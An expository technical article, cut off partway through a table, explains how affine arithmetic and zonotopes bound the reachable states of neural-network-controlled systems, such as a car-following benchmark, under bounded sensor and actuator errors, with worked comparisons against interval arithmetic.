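# Affine arithmetic for verifying neural-network controllers under sensor and actuator error

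## Bounded errors and the control loop to be verified

Affine arithmetic computes guaranteed ranges for quantities that depend on the same uncertain inputs. It is a form of self-validated computation, in which a program computes a bound on the error of each result along with the result itself. In *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) explain that the method can account for both rounding errors inside the computer and external sources of error, such as measurement errors and manufacturing tolerances. It can be used to check whether a neural network that controls a machine keeps it safe when the sensors and actuators are slightly inaccurate.

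A neural-network controller is hard to verify because nobody writes a complete specification for it. Engineers train it on examples, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) points out that examples specify the right behaviour only at isolated points. Engineers therefore cannot follow the usual aviation practice of specifying each software component completely and then verifying it against its specification. Clavière and colleagues instead verify the machine and its controller together, against a requirement on the whole system, such as "no collision".

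### A car that keeps its distance

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable small example, one of twelve test problems in a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. A car follows another along a straight road. The follower starts between 10 and 11 metres along the road, at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres, at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and then brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above a safe distance of 10 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, which is about 52 metres in total at the start.

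The physical system under control is the plant. Here it consists of the two cars in motion, and for the follower it obeys

$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad \dot{a} = -2a + 2u - 0.0001\,v^2,$$

where $x$ is position, $v$ speed, $a$ acceleration and $u$ the controller's command. The last term is air drag. The car does not obey a command at once: its acceleration approaches the commanded value with a lag of about half a second.

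Every 0.1 seconds the sensors take a reading, the neural network turns the reading into a command, and the actuator (throttle or brake) applies that command until the next one arrives. One such cycle is a control step, so five seconds contain fifty of them. Plant, sensors, network and actuator together form a closed loop, because each command changes what the sensors read next. If $s_k$ stands for the state of the plant at step $k$ (all the positions, speeds and accelerations), one trip around the loop is

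$$y_k = h(s_k) + \nu_k, \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = f(s_k,\; u_k + w_k).$$

Here $h$ selects the quantities the sensors measure, $\nu_k$ is the sensor error, $\pi$ is the network, $w_k$ is the actuator error, and $f$ advances the plant by one control step.

In the feed-forward network $\pi$, numbers pass through the layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The two activation functions that matter below are ReLU and tanh. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, which is useful in the last layer when the actuator has a maximum force. Clavière and colleagues give a ReLU network small enough to compute by hand.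 With inputs 1 and 2, its first hidden neuron computes $\max(0, -1 + 8 + 5) = 12$ and its second $\max(0, 3 - 16 + 6) = 0$. The output layer applies no ReLU and gives $-0.5 \times 12 + 1 \times 0 + 2 = -4$. The car's network works the same way, with five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed.

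Verifying the network alone, as much early work did, is not enough to show that the controlled system is safe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) shows why. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and one well-known property of its neural version is that the network commands a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The aircraft can still collide when the network has this property, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on the network's next command, a second later.

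The timing of the control step is part of the system to be verified. Sasaki and colleagues include a pendulum that must swing to within a certain angle by 0.5 seconds and stay there until 1 second. Three tools proved that its controller meets this requirement when it issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, modelled the network as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the controller missed the deadline.

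### Bounded and statistical errors

The published car benchmark gives the network exact readings, but real range sensors have errors. Calafiore (2026), in *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements*, mentions a LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, that is repeatable to ±3 centimetres. If this is treated as a bounded error, the true distance lies between 79.97 and 80.03 metres whenever the sensor shows 80.00. The bound doesn't specify how likely each error is, so a safety proof has to cover errors that average out over the fifty steps, stay at +3 centimetres throughout, or vary in whatever pattern is most dangerous.

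A statistical error model assigns probabilities to the possible errors instead. It often uses a Gaussian distribution, which sets no limit on the size of an error, so the resulting guarantees cannot be certain. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos et al., 2026) estimates a system's parameters under unbounded noise and gives a set that contains the true parameters with high probability.

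Bounds can come from the physics of the sensor, calibration data or the manufacturer's specifications. Calafiore also lists a cruder source, a Gaussian cut off at three standard deviations. This deserves some suspicion, because a single Gaussian error falls outside the cut-off about 0.27% of the time. In a five-second run of fifty independent readings, the chance that at least one error does so is nearly 13%. A proof built on this bound would be mathematically correct, but its assumption would be false whenever that happened.

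Calafiore argues for bounding errors because engineers often do not know their distribution. Equipment ages and field conditions change, so a fixed limit may be more credible than a normal distribution. However, bounded models are pessimistic. They treat a run in which fifty errors all take their worst-case values the same as any ordinary run, so a controller that would fail once in a billion years counts as unsafe.

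### Why many simulations do not add up to a proof

The obvious alternative is to simulate the car from many starting states with random sensor errors and watch the gap. A single unsafe run proves that the controller can fail, provided the simulator computed it accurately. Safe runs are much weaker evidence, because the starting states and errors form a continuum that no finite number of runs can cover. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, cautions that sampled trajectories can miss reachable states.

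Testing only the extreme values is still impractical. The car example has four uncertain starting values, and the errors in the distance readings add fifty more unknowns. Setting each of the 54 to its lowest or highest value gives $2^{54}$ combinations, about 18 quadrillion, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a million runs per second. Even then, the worst case in a nonlinear system need not lie at the extremes.

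Random simulation supports a statistical claim. If a million independent runs are all safe, then with 95% confidence fewer than about three in a million runs drawn in the same way would fail. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (2026) observes that such conclusions depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent the real ones. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), statistical methods can handle larger systems than set-based proofs can, but they give a weaker guarantee. For a large network, that may be the only guarantee available.

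### Reachable sets, and what "unknown" means

A proof replaces individual runs by sets. The reachable set $R_k$ contains every state the closed loop can be in at step $k$, from every allowed start and under every allowed error. It begins as the set of starting states, and each control step maps it to the next:

$$R_{k+1} = \{\, f(s,\; \pi(h(s)+\nu)+w) \;:\; s \in R_k,\ \nu \text{ and } w \text{ within their bounds} \,\}.$$

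The car is safe if no reachable set contains a state in which the gap is too small. This must also hold between control steps, since two cars can touch and part again within a tenth of a second. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for checking only separate instants.

In general, nobody can compute these sets exactly. For nonlinear plants the safety question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation $\hat{R}_k$, a set of simpler shape that contains all of $R_k$ and possibly other states. A method is sound if the set it computes always contains every state that can occur.

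Soundness guarantees that $R_k$ lies inside $\hat{R}_k$, so if $\hat{R}_k$ contains no unsafe state, neither does $R_k$, and the system is proven safe. If $\hat{R}_k$ does contain an unsafe state, such as a gap one metre too short, the car may be able to reach that state, or the approximation may have added it. The calculation cannot distinguish these cases, so the result is "unknown".

Tools often report a third verdict, "falsified", which comes from a separate search for a run that violates the property. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property, and returns "unknown" if its time budget runs out before either succeeds.

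A verification tool can return "unknown" for a safe system or a dangerous one. In the 2026 competition, CORA returned "unknown" for one controller of a double pendulum, an arm with two links. Two other tools, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, proved the same controller safe after dividing the starting states into 225 and 72 pieces respectively. Bak and Tran's method failed to prove the neural ACAS Xu safe, so they refined the analysis step by step until it found collisions in the original system. They had assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that only flies straight.

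If the over-approximation is too loose, verification returns "unknown" even for an excellent controller.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

The simplest way to compute an over-approximation is interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore formalised in the 1960s. It replaces each number by a lower and an upper bound and calculates with the bounds:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d], \qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c].$$

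For a product, the new bounds are the smallest and largest of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. The computer rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding never excludes a possible value. For the two cars, the initial gap is $[90,110]-[10,11]=[79,100]$ metres. These bounds are exact because the two positions vary independently.

Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide when two operands depend on the same unknown. This is called the dependency problem. For example, if $x$ lies in $[2,5]$, then $x - x$ is always zero, but the subtraction rule gives $[2-5,\;5-2]=[-3,3]$. The rule uses only the bounds of each operand, which don't show that both operands are the same quantity.

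Stolfi and de Figueiredo give a less artificial case, $x(10-x)$ for $x$ in $[3,5]$. The second factor lies in $[5,7]$, so interval arithmetic gives $[3,5]\times[5,7]=[15,35]$. The true range is $[21,25]$, which is one fifth as wide, because $10-x$ decreases as $x$ increases.

One might hope that a better sensor would cure this. It does not. For $x$ in $[3.9,4.1]$, a tenth of the original uncertainty, interval arithmetic gives $[23.01,25.01]$ and the true range is $[23.79,24.19]$, which is again a factor of five. A little algebra shows why. Let $x$ lie within $r$ of 4, with $r$ at most 1. The interval result then has width

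$$(4+r)(6+r)-(4-r)(6-r)=20r,$$

and the true range has width

$$(4+r)(6-r)-(4-r)(6+r)=4r.$$

The ratio is five for every $r$. Near $x=4$, a small increase in $x$ raises the product by six times that amount through the first factor and lowers it by four times that amount through the second, so the real effect is $6-4=2$. Interval arithmetic discards the signs and adds the two magnitudes, which gives 10.

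Splitting the input tightens the bounds. Cutting $[3,5]$ into ten equal pieces, evaluating each separately and joining the results shrinks the bounds to $[20.4,26]$, but takes ten times the work.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo note that the excess factors tend to multiply in a long calculation. In a control loop, an excess of 20% per step would make the bounds about nine thousand times too wide after the car's fifty steps. Feedback makes this worse, because a good controller works by cancelling deviations. Suppose the gap is off by some amount $g$ between −1 and 1 metre, and the controller removes half of the deviation at each step. The new deviation is $g-0.5g$, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and computes $[-1,1]-[-0.5,0.5]=[-1.5,1.5]$. After ten steps the real deviation is at most a millimetre, but the interval bound has grown to 58 metres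 either way. Affine arithmetic avoids this by replacing the pair of bounds with an affine form, in which each source of uncertainty keeps its own term, so $g$ and $0.5g$ can cancel.

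## How affine arithmetic keeps track of shared uncertainty

Affine arithmetic represents the deviation $g$, which lies between −1 and 1 metre, by an unknown $\varepsilon_1$ with the same limits. The controller's correction is $0.5\varepsilon_1$, so the new deviation is $\varepsilon_1-0.5\varepsilon_1=0.5\varepsilon_1$. After ten steps the deviation is $\varepsilon_1/1024$, which is exact, whereas interval arithmetic gave a bound of 58 metres.

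The method comes from computer graphics. In *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, Comba and Stolfi (1993) wanted reliable bounds for tracing light rays and for finding the cells of space that a curved surface passes through. In a two-dimensional test, they divided a square into cells and discarded each cell they could prove was empty. The curve entered 66 cells. Interval arithmetic needed 847 evaluations of the curve's formula and failed to discard 180 empty cells, while affine arithmetic needed 451 evaluations and left only four. Stolfi later developed the method with Luiz Henrique de Figueiredo, and they write in *Affine Arithmetic* (de Figueiredo and Stolfi, 2004) that it "keeps track of first-order correlations between computed and input quantities", meaning the linear part of the dependence.

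### Affine forms and noise symbols

An affine form expresses a quantity as a central value plus a weighted sum of unknowns:

$$\hat{x} = x_0 + x_1\varepsilon_1 + x_2\varepsilon_2 + \dots + x_n\varepsilon_n, \qquad -1 \le \varepsilon_i \le 1.$$

The number $x_0$ is the central value. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a noise symbol, which stands for one source of uncertainty, and its coefficient $x_i$ gives the size of that source's effect on $x$. The form is largest when every symbol takes the sign of its coefficient and smallest when every symbol takes the opposite sign. Its range is therefore

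$$[\,x_0 - r,\; x_0 + r\,], \qquad r = |x_1| + |x_2| + \dots + |x_n|.$$

In the car example, the lead car's starting position of 90 to 110 metres becomes $100+10\varepsilon_1$. The follower's position is $10.5+0.5\varepsilon_2$, so the gap is $89.5+10\varepsilon_1-0.5\varepsilon_2$. The gap's range is $[79,100]$, the same as interval arithmetic gave.

Affine and interval arithmetic give different results when the calculation uses the gap again. Suppose both cars hold their starting speeds for one second, with the follower at $30.1+0.1\varepsilon_3$ metres per second and the lead car at $32.1+0.1\varepsilon_4$. The new gap is $91.5+10\varepsilon_1-0.5\varepsilon_2-0.1\varepsilon_3+0.1\varepsilon_4$. Subtracting the old gap cancels both starting positions and leaves $2-0.1\varepsilon_3+0.1\varepsilon_4$, so the gap has grown by between 1.8 and 2.2 metres. Subtracting the two intervals instead,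 $[80.8,102.2]-[79,100]$, gives a change between −19.2 and 23.2 metres.

Any interval $[a,b]$ becomes an affine form with central value $(a+b)/2$, coefficient $(b-a)/2$ and a new noise symbol. A programmer must convert each quantity only once, because each conversion creates its own symbol. *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package*, from INTLAB, a Matlab toolbox for reliable computing, converts the interval $[2,3]$ twice and subtracts the results. This gives $[-1,1]$, no better than interval arithmetic. Converting the interval once and subtracting the form from itself gives zero.

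The method is sound because of a property that Stolfi and de Figueiredo call its fundamental invariant. At every point in a calculation, there is one assignment of values to the noise symbols that makes every affine form equal the true value of its quantity. If the lead car starts at 97 metres, then $\varepsilon_1$ is −0.3 in every form that contains it, and the method works without anyone knowing that value.

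This condition is stronger than requiring each quantity to lie inside its own range. Suppose $x$ has the form $2+\varepsilon_1$ and $y$ always equals $x$. The form $2-\varepsilon_1$ would give $y$ the correct range, $[1,3]$, but adding the two forms would give exactly 4, when the true sum can be anything from 2 to 6. Every operation must therefore preserve the invariant. If the inputs also satisfy it, then so does the final result, whose range must contain the true value.

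### The joint range is a zonotope

Stolfi and de Figueiredo illustrate shared noise symbols with two forms:

$$\hat{x} = 20 - 4\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_3 + 3\varepsilon_4, \qquad \hat{y} = 10 - 2\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_4.$$

Separately, $x$ lies in $[11,29]$ and $y$ in $[6,14]$, but not every point in the rectangle formed by these ranges is possible. $x$ reaches 29 only when $\varepsilon_1$ is −1 and both $\varepsilon_3$ and $\varepsilon_4$ are 1. Then $y=11+\varepsilon_2$, which lies between 10 and 12.

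To find all the possible pairs, write the two forms as one equation between vectors:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x\\ y\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 20\\ 10\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon_1\begin{pmatrix} -4\\ -2\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon_2\begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 1\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon_3\begin{pmatrix} 2\\ 0\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon_4\begin{pmatrix} 3\\ -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector that multiplies a noise symbol is called a generator. If only $\varepsilon_1$ varies, the point moves along a line segment centred on $(20,10)$. Sliding that segment back and forth along the second generator sweeps out a parallelogram, and sliding the parallelogram along the third sweeps out a hexagon. The fourth generator produces an octagon with an area of 100, compared with 144 for the rectangle.

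The octagon is a zonotope, the centrally symmetric convex set of joint values that several affine forms allow. The same construction works for any number of quantities. If $c$ is the vector of central values and the columns of the matrix $G$ are the generators, the zonotope is

$$Z = \{\, c + G\varepsilon \;:\; -1 \le \varepsilon_i \le 1 \,\}.$$

In an earlier conference talk, de Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002), in *Affine Arithmetic*, simply call the method "zonotope arithmetic".

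Any weighted sum of the quantities can be bounded exactly over the zonotope, which is useful for a safety proof. In the example above, the $\varepsilon_1$ terms cancel in $x-2y$, leaving $-2\varepsilon_2+2\varepsilon_3+5\varepsilon_4$, which lies within ±9. The rectangle gives only the looser bound of ±17. The car's safety condition is also a weighted sum, since it subtracts 1.4 times the follower's speed and a further 10 metres from the gap.

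### Shared unknowns and statistical correlation

"Correlation" has an unusual meaning in this literature. *Affine Arithmetic*, a project page from the University of Campinas, calls two quantities partially correlated when their joint values fill only part of the rectangle formed by their ranges. Statistical correlation measures how strongly two quantities tend to rise and fall together. It requires probabilities, whereas a noise symbol has limits but no probability distribution.

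Error bounds and standard deviations add differently. Suppose fifty separate errors of up to 3 centimetres each accumulate. Affine arithmetic adds the magnitudes and gives a bound of 150 centimetres. If 3 centimetres were instead the standard deviation of each error, and the errors were statistically independent, their sum would have a standard deviation of only about 21 centimetres.

Separate noise symbols allow every combination of values, including the one in which all the errors are equal, so they don't assume statistical independence. Giving two errors separate symbols is therefore always sound, although the bounds may be loose. If two errors share a symbol, the analysis assumes an exact relationship between them, and the proof is valid only if that relationship holds.

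### Sums, scalings and rounding

For known constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\zeta$, the rule for a weighted sum is to combine the coefficients symbol by symbol:

$$\alpha\hat{x}+\beta\hat{y}+\zeta = (\alpha x_0+\beta y_0+\zeta) + (\alpha x_1+\beta y_1)\varepsilon_1 + \dots + (\alpha x_n+\beta y_n)\varepsilon_n.$$

Apart from rounding, this is exact. Identities such as $3x-x=2x$ hold again, and a calculation made up only of such steps gives the true range.

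INTLAB's demonstration shows how much this matters when a calculation repeats. It starts with two quantities between −1 and 1 and applies the following map five times:

$$x' = 0.5x + y, \qquad y' = -0.5x + 0.5y.$$

The map rotates and shrinks the square set of starting values. Affine arithmetic gives final bounds of ±0.719 for $x$ and ±0.375 for $y$, which are exact to the digits shown. Interval arithmetic gives ±3.094 and ±2.188, which are wider than the starting bounds. After every step, it fits an upright box around the tilted set and then treats the box's empty corners as possible values.

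Rounding needs more care in affine arithmetic than in interval arithmetic, where the computer can round each bound outwards. Comba and Stolfi warn that "any kind of rounding is wrong", because changing a coefficient in either direction changes the relationship with other quantities. Suppose $x=\varepsilon_1$ and $z=x/3$, and the computer keeps three decimals. Rounding outwards gives $z=0.334\varepsilon_1$. Computing $z-0.334x$ would then give exactly zero, although the true value can be as large as 0.00067.

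Adding a new term for the rounding error fixes this. The form $0.333\varepsilon_1+0.001\varepsilon_2$ covers every true value of $z$, and $z-0.334x$ becomes $-0.001\varepsilon_1+0.001\varepsilon_2$, which contains the right answer. The computer can round the coefficient of $\varepsilon_2$ upwards because that symbol appears nowhere else yet. Some programs skip this step when rounding errors are negligible compared with sensor errors, but their results are then not strict proofs.

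### Products and remainder terms

Multiplying two affine forms produces products of noise symbols, such as $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$, which an affine form cannot contain. Affine arithmetic handles this and every other nonlinear operation by picking a linear function close to the true one and finding an upper bound on the difference. It then adds a remainder term, which is a new noise symbol with that bound as its coefficient.

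Stolfi and de Figueiredo work through the product of

$$\hat{x}=30-4\varepsilon_1+2\varepsilon_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{y}=20+3\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_3.$$

Multiplying out gives

$$\hat{x}\hat{y} = 600 + 10\varepsilon_1 + 40\varepsilon_2 + 30\varepsilon_3 + (-4\varepsilon_1+2\varepsilon_2)(3\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_3).$$

The coefficient of $\varepsilon_1$ is small because the symbol pulls the two factors in opposite directions: it contributes $30\times3=90$ through $y$ and $-4\times20=-80$ through $x$. Only the last part is nonlinear. Its first factor is at most 6 in magnitude and its second at most 4, so their product is at most 24. The result is

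$$\hat{z} = 600 + 10\varepsilon_1 + 40\varepsilon_2 + 30\varepsilon_3 + 24\varepsilon_4,$$

with the range $600\pm104=[496,704]$.

Interval arithmetic multiplies $[24,36]$ by $[16,24]$ and gets $[384,864]$.

Both factors are always positive, so their product is smallest when $\varepsilon_2=\varepsilon_3=-1$. It then equals $(28-4\varepsilon_1)(19+3\varepsilon_1)=532+8\varepsilon_1-12\varepsilon_1^2$, whose minimum is 512, at $\varepsilon_1=-1$. The product is largest when $\varepsilon_2=\varepsilon_3=1$, where it equals $672+12\varepsilon_1-12\varepsilon_1^2$ and peaks at 675. The true range is therefore $[512,675]$. Stolfi and de Figueiredo print $[528,675]$, but 528 is the value at $\varepsilon_1=+1$, which is higher than the value at $\varepsilon_1=-1$. The affine range is 1.28 times as wide as the corrected true range, and the interval range is 2.94 times as wide.

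The affine result also separates the uncertainty by source. Of the total deviation of 104, the original unknowns account for 80 and the linear approximation for 24. If a safety proof fails, an engineer can use this breakdown to judge whether a better sensor or a tighter calculation would help more.

The nonlinear part lies between −24 and about 2.1, so ±24 covers many positive values that never occur. Comba and Stolfi's more precise rule adds the midpoint of the actual range to the central value and uses half the range's width as the remainder. This lowers the upper bound from 704 to about 682 and leaves the lower bound at 496. Comba and Stolfi doubted that such gains were worth the extra work.

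Adding a remainder term loses information. In the example, $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ determine $\varepsilon_4$, but later steps treat it as a separate unknown. However, because the approximation error has its own symbol, it can cancel later. If a program computes $u=x/y$, then $v=\sqrt{u}$ and then $u-v$, the division error appears in both $u$ and $v$, and part of it cancels in $u-v$. Comba and Stolfi therefore advise computing a repeated expression only once. In $(x^2+1)/(x^2-1)$, evaluating $x^2$ twice would create two unrelated remainder terms for the same error.

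### Choosing the linear function

For a function of one variable, the linear approximation is a straight line, and there is more than one sensible choice. The minimax line, also called the Chebyshev approximation, minimizes the largest error. The minimum-range line keeps the range of the result as narrow as possible. The table compares both with a horizontal line, which is equivalent to interval arithmetic, for $\sqrt{x}$ with $\hat{x}=1+0.75\varepsilon_1$, so that $x$ lies in $[0.25,1.75]$.

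| Line | Slope | Remainder coefficient | Range of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 0 | 0.412 | [0.500, 1.323] |
| Minimum-range | 0.378 | 0.128 | [0.500, 1.323] |
| Minimax | 0.549 | 0.047 | [0.500, 1.416] |

The minimum-range line gives the true range, but its remainder is almost three times as large as the minimax line's. With a larger remainder, less of the result's uncertainty can cancel against other quantities later. The minimax line preserves more of the dependence, but its range includes values up to 1.416 that the square root never reaches.

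Those extra values can cause a calculation to fail. For $1/x$ with $x$ in $[1,9]$, the minimax line gives a range from −0.33 to 1, although $1/x$ is positive throughout that interval. A later square root or division would be undefined for part of the range. The minimum-range line gives $[0.11,1]$. De Figueiredo and Stolfi note in their talk that minimum-range approximation "preserves signs".

Neither minimum-range nor minimax lines always give tighter bounds. Rump and Kashiwagi (2015), in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, expanded $(x-3)^8$ into nine separate terms and evaluated them for $x$ within 0.0001 of 4. The true result lies within 0.001 of 1. Interval arithmetic gave $[-658,660]$, minimum-range lines gave $[0.945,1.063]$, and minimax lines gave $[0.978,1.026]$. In INTLAB's demonstration, however, minimum-range lines give a tighter upper bound for $\sin(x-x^2)$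 with $x$ in $[0.5,0.6]$, at 0.2475 compared with 0.2499 for minimax lines.

LeanCert's *Affine Arithmetic*, part of a library for the proof-checking system Lean, describes the minimax rule but uses a simpler method for $1/x$, converting the affine form to an interval before inverting it. This method is sound, but the conversion discards the dependence on the original noise symbols.

### Why the remainder shrinks with the square of the width

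The previous example of $x(10-x)$, with $x$ within $r$ of 4, shows the main advantage of affine forms for small errors. Interval arithmetic gave a width of $20r$, always five times the true width of $4r$. With $\hat{x}=4+r\varepsilon_1$, the affine product is

$$(4+r\varepsilon_1)(6-r\varepsilon_1) = 24 + 2r\varepsilon_1 - r^2\varepsilon_1^2,$$

which the quick product rule covers with $24+2r\varepsilon_1+r^2\varepsilon_2$. Its width is $4r+2r^2$, or $1+r/2$ times the true width. At $r=1$ the affine bounds are 50% too wide, and at $r=0.1$ only 5%, so here a better sensor does help.

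The same holds for any smooth function of one variable. Suppose $f$ has a second derivative no larger than $M$ in magnitude on the interval $[a,b]$, whose width is $w=b-a$. Let $L$ be the straight line that meets the curve at both ends of the interval. Between the ends, the difference is

$$f(x)-L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}f''(\xi)\,(x-a)(x-b)$$

for some point $\xi$ in the interval. The product $(x-a)(x-b)$ is largest in magnitude at the midpoint, where it is $w^2/4$, so the curve and the line differ by at most $Mw^2/8$. If the curve bends in only one direction, it lies entirely on one side of the line. Moving the line halfway towards the farthest point of the curve then halves the error, and this gives the minimax line, whose remainder coefficient is at most $Mw^2/16$.

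The minimum-range line takes its slope from one end of the interval. By Taylor's theorem, its remainder coefficient is at most $Mw^2/4$. That bound is four times as large, but it shrinks at the same rate. For the product of two affine forms, the quick rule's remainder is the product of their total deviations, so halving both deviations divides the remainder by four.

In all these cases, the linear part of the result shrinks in proportion to the input width and the remainder shrinks with the square of that width, so the remainder's share of the total falls as the inputs become more precise. If every uncertainty in $(30-4\varepsilon_1+2\varepsilon_2)(20+3\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_3)$ were ten times smaller, the linear deviation would fall from 80 to 8 and the remainder from 24 to 0.24. The affine range would be only 3% too wide, while the interval range would still be three times too wide.

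Comba and Stolfi point out that this gain in the final result grows roughly exponentially with the number of steps in a calculation, because halving the input widths makes every step relatively more accurate. The gain also reduces the number of pieces the input ranges must be split into. According to Stolfi and de Figueiredo, the number of pieces needed to approximate a function of $n$ inputs to within a tolerance $\delta$ grows like $1/\delta^{n}$ with intervals and like $1/\delta^{n/2}$ with affine forms. For four inputs, a tenfold finer tolerance takes 10,000 times as many pieces with intervals but only 100 times as many with affine forms.

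The law can fail near a maximum or minimum, where the true range also shrinks with the square of the input width, so the relative error need not improve. De Figueiredo and Stolfi give the example $(10+x)(10-x)$ with $x$ between $-u$ and $u$. The true range has width $u^2$ and the affine range has width $2u^2$, twice as large for every $u$. Interval arithmetic gives a width of $40u$. The law can also fail at a kink, such as that of ReLU at zero, because its derivation assumes a smooth function. There the remainder shrinks only in proportion to the input width.

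The law gives only a weak guarantee for wide inputs. When $x$ ranges over $[1,2]$, the true range of $(x-3)^8$ is $[1,256]$, but affine arithmetic applied to the multiplied-out formula gives roughly $[-44{,}000,\;52{,}000]$. In *Taylor forms*, a review of related methods, Neumaier (2002) describes them as naturally suited to inputs known to the accuracy of engineering measurements, with errors of up to a few percent. A laser sensor with an error of 3 centimetres in 80 metres is well within that limit, but the lead car's starting position, uncertain by 10 metres either way, is outside it.

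### Affine forms and first-order Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial uncertainties plus an interval that covers the error. A linear Taylor model looks much like an affine form, but it collects the errors that arise during the calculation in its interval, while affine arithmetic keeps them under separate symbols.

The square of $x=4+\varepsilon_1$, the same $x$ as before, is $16+8\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_1^2$, and the last term lies between 0 and 1. A first-order Taylor model stores this as $16+8\varepsilon_1+[0,1]$, and an affine form with a minimax line stores it as $16.5+8\varepsilon_1+0.5\varepsilon_2$. A controller might subtract half of the square from the square when it works with a deviation. The Taylor model's error interval then becomes $[0,1]-[0,0.5]=[-0.5,1]$, which is wider than before. The affine remainder becomes $0.5\varepsilon_2-0.25\varepsilon_2=0.25\varepsilon_2$,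 which is half as wide as before and a third as wide as the Taylor model's new interval.

Neumaier says this expansion in intermediate errors is what distinguishes affine arithmetic. In *Implementation of Taylor Models in CORA 2018*, Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper (2018) describe interval arithmetic as a Taylor model of order zero and affine arithmetic as one of order one when the inputs are intervals. They add that affine forms in general are not a special case of Taylor models, because an affine form can have more noise symbols than there are inputs.

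Sources agree less about how affine arithmetic relates to Eldon Hansen's generalised interval arithmetic of 1975. Althoff and colleagues call the two conceptually identical. UNICAMP's page lists as an important difference that Hansen's method merges approximation errors with the input uncertainties, so those errors cannot cancel later. This difference matters in a feedback loop, as the halved square example shows.

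For some time it was unclear how large an advantage affine arithmetic has over the best alternatives. Neumaier complained in 2002 that published experiments compared it only with plain interval evaluation, and not with centred forms, which also use a linear approximation around the middle of the input range. He concluded that nobody could yet judge its merits. His objection applies to the graphics test with 180 empty cells and to most of the comparisons in INTLAB's demonstration.

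### Later improvements

Affine arithmetic can give a wider range than interval arithmetic, even in a simple calculation. If $x$ lies in $[1,3]$, its affine form is $2+\varepsilon_1$, and the quick product rule gives $x^2=4+4\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$, whose range is $[-1,9]$. Interval multiplication gives the correct range, $[1,9]$. If a program then computed $1/x^2$ in affine arithmetic, it would stop with a division-by-zero error, although $x^2$ is never less than 1.

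Rump and Kashiwagi fix this by carrying an ordinary interval alongside each affine form. Every operation updates both, and the true value must lie in the overlap of the two ranges. In the example, the overlap is $[1,9]$, so the program can choose its line for $1/x$ on that interval and continue. The resulting range is never wider than the one interval arithmetic gives. De Figueiredo and Stolfi had proposed the idea in 1997, but Rump and Kashiwagi found that Stolfi's software didn't use it.

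They also extended the two kinds of line to functions that bend one way and then the other, such as tanh. Earlier formulas covered only functions that bend in one direction. For products, they compared several ways to tighten the remainder and concluded that these help little in practice, because the linear terms usually dominate. When the two factors share no noise symbols, the quick rule already gives the smallest possible remainder.

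Tracking shared uncertainty takes extra time. Rump and Kashiwagi solved a system of 20 linear equations whose coefficients were uncertain by one part in 100 million. Affine arithmetic took 1.6 seconds, partly because of overhead in Matlab, while interval arithmetic took 0.07 seconds. The affine bounds were typically about two million times narrower.

Their most striking test is the Hénon map, a two-variable formula that feeds its own output back in as the next input:

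$$x' = 1 - 1.057x^2 + y, \qquad y' = 0.3x.$$

With these constants the map is close to chaotic. Starting from values known to within 0.00001, interval arithmetic reached infinite bounds after 46 steps. The affine bounds widened slightly, then narrowed, and stayed small for all 500 steps, but only when every rounding error received its own noise symbol. When the software pooled these errors in a single component without a symbol, the bounds became infinite after 74 steps. INTLAB's demonstration shows that the pooled setting also removes the symbols from the remainders of products, so rounding may not be the only cause. The run with separate symbols created about 2,500 of them over the 500 steps.

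## Writing sensor and actuator errors as noise symbols

Each control step $k$ has a sensor error $\nu_k$ and an actuator error $w_k$. An engineer has to write these errors as affine forms before affine arithmetic can carry them through the control loop. For each source of error, the engineer must decide how large its coefficient should be and whether the next step reuses its noise symbol or gets a new one. In the velocity example below, the second decision changes the bound by a factor of six.

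The table gives a model for each common error. Here $p_k$ is the true value of a measured quantity at step $k$, $u$ is a command, and the Greek letters are noise symbols. A model is exact if it allows the same combinations of values as the description of the error.

| Error | Affine model | Symbol at the next step | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | $p_k + b\beta$ | Reused | Yes |
| Fresh noise | $p_k + n\eta_k$ | New | Yes |
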